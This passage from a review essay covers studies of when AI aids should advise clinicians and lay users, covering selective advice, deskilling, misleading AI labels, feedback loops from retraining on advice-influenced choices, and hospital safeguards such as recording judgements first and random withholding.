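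Participants adopted the advice unchanged 73.5% of the time under the learned policy and 30.5% of the time when they always received it. Scarcity seems to be one reason, since among people who received advice at random times, those who got less of it followed it more closely.

The learned policy also changed the kind of error people made. With estimates above 30% counted as high risk, false alarms fell from 38% under constant advice to 23%, but the share of real violators rated low risk rose from 42% to 51%. That would be a bad trade-off for a cancer aid, and a designer would need something like a reward table to prevent it.

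A policy of this kind depends only on whether the advice is likely to be better than the person's own answer. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, argue that it should also depend on whether the person will accept the advice and how much effort a disagreement takes. Suppose that a clinician and an aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, and the aid is right in 60% of such cases. If the clinician accepts the advice 30% of the time, regardless of who is right, giving it improves the chance of a correct diagnosis by 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06. If the time spent on the disagreement is worth 0.08 of a correct diagnosis, the aid should not advise. With a clinician who accepts the advice 70% of the time, the gain is 0.14 and the aid should advise.

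Their method needs a record of each expert's first judgement, confidence and response to advice, and they tested it on simulated experts. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) studied tasks with several steps. In their toy environment, suggesting the ideal next action could leave users worse off than giving no help, because a user who rejects the suggestion falls back on their own choice.

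### Learning what kind of help to give

An aid can offer partial or optional help, as well as silence or a full recommendation. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a program chose among four options: no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation shown only if the user clicked for them. The participants were members of the public, who picked the better of two sets of exercises for an invented person.

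The researchers first gave 142 people help chosen largely at random, then learned from the records. They sorted the questions into 64 situations according to the topic, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done so far, and the person's *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. For each situation, the program estimated the average reward that followed each kind of help and chose the best. The reward was

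$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, $d$ is 1 if the person later answers a test question on the same topic correctly without help, and $\lambda$ sets how much teaching matters.

With $\lambda = 0$, so that only immediate accuracy counted, the program beat the usual practice of always showing a recommendation and an explanation in both experiments, which had 316 and 964 participants. In the first, people with a high need for cognition reached 75% accuracy, against 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, people with a low need for cognition reached 77%, against 73% for the AI. Harvard's engineering school announced the journal publication in 2026 and described complementarity "in many cases", which is generous, since only one group in each experiment clearly beat the AI.

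Buçinca and colleagues also told the program when the AI was wrong, which no hospital could do, and they call this simplification unrealistic. Much of what the program learned was to withhold help on those questions. Even so, scores could have been much higher. If people had accepted every correct recommendation and answered the remaining questions as well as they did alone, they would have scored 0.714 + 0.286 × 0.59 = 88%.

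Improving people's later unaided performance was harder. A version of the program that aimed to do this did better at it than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only for people with a low need for cognition. It was never clearly better than ordinary advice.

These programs learned from earlier participants, but Modiste, which Bhatt, Chen and colleagues describe in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, starts with no information about its user and learns during the session. For each new question, one version finds the most similar questions the person has already answered, compares the person's error rates on them under each kind of support, and usually picks the kind with the lowest rate, though it sometimes tries kinds it has rarely used.

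Eighty members of the public took part. In an image task, 30 participants named animals alone, with a model's prediction, or with other people's votes. This version of Modiste produced fewer errors than any fixed kind of support. However, the researchers had designed the task to favor personalized support by degrading the images so that the model failed on some animals and the votes on others. In a test of general knowledge, people with Modiste beat people working alone but did no better than people who always saw a language model's answer. Each version had only 5 or 10 users. Modiste also needs the correct answer after every question, which is rarely available in a clinic.

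| | Participants | Better than unaided people? | Better than ordinary advice? | Better than the machine alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barata and colleagues | 89 dermatologists | Yes | Yes, on melanoma | Not tested on the same cases |
| Noti and Chen | 1,096 lay people | Yes | Yes | About level |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 316 and 964 lay people | Yes | Yes | In one of two groups each time |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 80 lay people | Yes | On images only | Not compared |

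The only system tested with clinicians is the one that adapts least to the individual user. It is unclear whether doctors would respond to selective advice as the lay participants did, partly because doctors may have more reason to trust their own first answer.

### What users learn from an aid

Users change too, and an aid could make them better or worse at working alone. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, ran two experiments in which medical trainees at a large Chinese teaching hospital learned to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. Surgery and laboratory examination had confirmed the malignant cases, and the benign nodules had not changed over three years.

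In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. During the workshop, half of them saw an AI system's outline of each nodule, its estimate of the probability of cancer and seven measurements. All the trainees then judged 30 scans, and half of each group had the same system to help them.

| AI in the workshop | AI when judging scans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
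| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |
| AI alone | | 83.3% |

Training with the AI improved later unaided accuracy by about three points, or one more correct scan in 30. It also made people better at using the aid: trainees who had seen it in the workshop went against its correct answers 15.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the others. The best group still scored slightly below the AI, so this is augmentation without complementarity. Trainees who had the AI only when judging scans found fewer cancers than those who never had it, about 71% compared with 79%. They were still more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms.

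The second experiment tested directly for skill loss in 240 new trainees. One group had the AI for only the first 15 scans. On the last 15, these trainees were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had worked alone throughout. A third group had seen only the nodule's position and the probability of cancer, and only in the workshop. They scored 82.4%.

So using an aid doesn't necessarily erode skill. He and colleagues contrast their result with studies in which people did worse after losing access to AI, including one in which a chatbot had given students complete solutions to mathematics problems. They suggest that the results differ because of what the user still has to do. A trainee given a scan and a probability can look for whatever made the nodule suspicious, whereas a student given a complete solution can copy it without reading the problem. The trainees were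 also competing for prizes.

The experiments tested one AI system over a short period, so they can't show whether the gain lasts. The comparison group practised without any second opinion, and a supervisor's answers might have taught the trainees as much as the AI did. Most importantly, the trainees were novices with little skill to lose, so the results may not apply to experienced clinicians, who could lose skill by relying on the AI.

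The evidence is less reassuring for experienced clinicians. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied bowel examinations at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detecting software, counting only examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Since this was a before-and-after comparison, a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. The study also can't show whether doctors lost skill or concentrated less because they had grown used to the software's help.

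If using an aid does make doctors worse at working alone, a hospital that compares aided with unaided work after a year of routine use may overestimate the aid's benefit, because part of the difference would come from that decline. The right baseline would be the same doctors' performance before the aid was introduced.

Learning from an aid can also make people's errors more alike. He and colleagues calculated how often three-person committees of their trainees would have been right by majority vote. Committees of trainees who had seen the AI only in the workshop would have been right 73.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% if their errors were unrelated. For trainees who had never seen the AI, the figures were 70.5% and 75.6%. The shared training improved individual performance but slightly increased the gap caused by shared mistakes. Practising on cases with the AI did not have this effect,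 and the gap for those trainees was about half as large. How both clinicians learned may therefore matter in any procedure that relies on the second to catch the first one's errors.

### Physicians who learn from a wrong label

The lung trainees had an accurate AI, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested what physicians learn when the AI is wrong and they can see evidence against it. Rather than diagnosing, each physician decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. Labels supposedly from an AI described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

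| | High-sensitivity label | Low-sensitivity label | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug that works: 70% recover with it, 20% without (105 physicians)** | | | |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Rated effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug that does nothing: 70% recover either way (118 physicians)** | | | |
| Patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Rated effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

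The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, their own decisions helped to make the labels look right. A typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high-sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. Anyone who compared only the number of recoveries would see a difference created by the physician's prescriptions. The correct comparison is between treated and untreated patients with the same label.

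This can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, the typical physician left about 19 "low-sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen 13 of them recover, which is plenty of evidence that the disease often clears up by itself. Yet the average physician rated the useless drug at 47 out of 100 for these patients. People tend to credit a treatment when recovery is common, with or without an AI.

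The participants were online volunteers who described themselves as doctors, and the task showed them only the label and the result. In practice, a clinician would know the drug's mechanism, the patient's history and perhaps the AI's track record. Vinas and colleagues also think that physicians would have weighed the evidence more carefully if the AI had carried a warning that it was experimental. The experiments show that outcome feedback does not automatically correct a wrong label, but such a label would probably not last as long in practice as it did in the experiments.

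### When the aid learns from its own advice

A learning aid can go wrong in the same way as these physicians. Its advice influences the choices that clinicians make after seeing it. If engineers retrain the aid on those choices, agreement that the aid caused will count as evidence that it was right.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients whose records look alike, 400 are ill. Clinicians working alone diagnose disease in 300 of the ill patients and wrongly diagnose it in 250 of the 600 healthy ones. Engineers then train an aid on these diagnoses, without data on which patients were actually ill. Because the clinicians diagnosed disease in 55% of these patients, the aid learns to suggest disease for all of them, with 55% confidence.

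In the first round, clinicians see this advice for 1,000 new patients of the same kind. Suppose they switch to the aid's answer at the rates Berger and Analytis's team found, 34% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong and they were right. They then catch 34 of the 100 ill patients they would have missed, but misdiagnose 70 of the 350 healthy patients they would have cleared. In total, they diagnose the disease in 654 patients instead of 550.

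The engineers retrain the aid on these choices, and its confidence rises to 65%. No one has learned anything new about the disease. In the second round, suppose that clinicians respond to the greater confidence by switching half as often again, at 51% and 30%:

| | Diagnosed ill | Ill patients found, of 400 | Healthy patients cleared, of 600 | Correct, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 550 | 300 | 350 | 650 |
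| First round | 654 | 334 | 280 | 614 |
| Second round | 706 | 351 | 245 | 596 |

After two rounds, the clinicians agree with the aid 71% of the time, up from 55%, but their accuracy has fallen from 65% to 60%. Agreement is the usual measure of success for a model of clinicians' choices, so by that measure the aid has improved. A method that treats experts' near-unanimous decisions as correct, as De-Arteaga's does where outcomes are missing, would be especially vulnerable to this error if the aid had caused the agreement.

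Knowing the outcomes would stop the aid's confidence from rising, because only 40% of these patients are ill, but it would not undo all the damage. Suppose the aid uses the clinician's choice as evidence, as in the dominance argument, which requires a choice made before the advice. When the clinicians work alone, 300 of the 550 patients they diagnose as ill really are ill (55%), so the best rule is to follow the clinician, which gets 650 right. In the second round, 351 of the 706 patients they diagnose as ill really are ill, just under half, so the best rule is to call everyone healthy, which gets 600 right. The clinicians know as much as before, but their recorded choices no longer reflect enough of that knowledge to be useful.

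Clinicians' choices that go against the aid's advice remain informative. In the first round, clinicians who cleared a patient against the aid's advice were right in 280 of 346 cases (81%), compared with 78% when they cleared patients on their own. Engineers who record what advice each clinician saw can therefore give more weight to an override than to an agreement.

### Safeguards and what they cost

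The simplest protection is to record the clinician's judgement before the advice appears and train only on that judgement. This takes a little extra time for every patient. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first had a small lead in Everett's trial, and if that lead was real, recording the judgement first may also give up some benefit.

A clinician who has used the aid for months does not make a fully independent first judgement either. Noti and Chen found this effect within a session of 50 cases. The algorithm in their experiment never gave a risk of zero. People who worked without advice gave zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who saw the algorithm's estimate for every case almost stopped giving zero, even in the first estimates they made before seeing it. Those who received advice only when the learned policy chose it gave zero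 11% of the time. Selective advice therefore seems to preserve people's independence better than constant advice, at least among lay participants over a short period.

A hospital can also withhold the advice for a random share of patients to measure how accurate clinicians now are without it, which would reveal a decline like the one in Poland. Estimating an unaided accuracy of around 70% to within five percentage points takes about 320 such patients. If the aid improves accuracy by five points, withholding it from 320 patients results in about 16 fewer correct diagnoses. Some hospitals may find that hard to justify once they believe that the aid works.

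The patients have to be chosen at random. A policy like Noti and Chen's already leaves many cases without advice, but those are the cases where it predicts the person will do well, so clinicians would look better on them than they are in general.

Neither measure detects habits that clinicians have absorbed from the aid, because they bring those habits to every case. Checking patients' outcomes would detect them. In the example, following up a random 50 of the 1,000 patients would find about 20 ill, or 40%, which is clearly incompatible with the aid's estimate of 65%. Fifty patients are enough because the drift is large, whereas detecting a drift of five points would take several hundred. Because of selective labels, the sample must include patients whom the clinicians cleared, so some healthy people would undergo a test to check the aid's accuracy.

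Finally, a hospital can keep the choices that its clinicians made before the aid arrived. These are the only choices that the aid's advice can't have influenced, and they are free to collect. They become less useful as the hospital changes.
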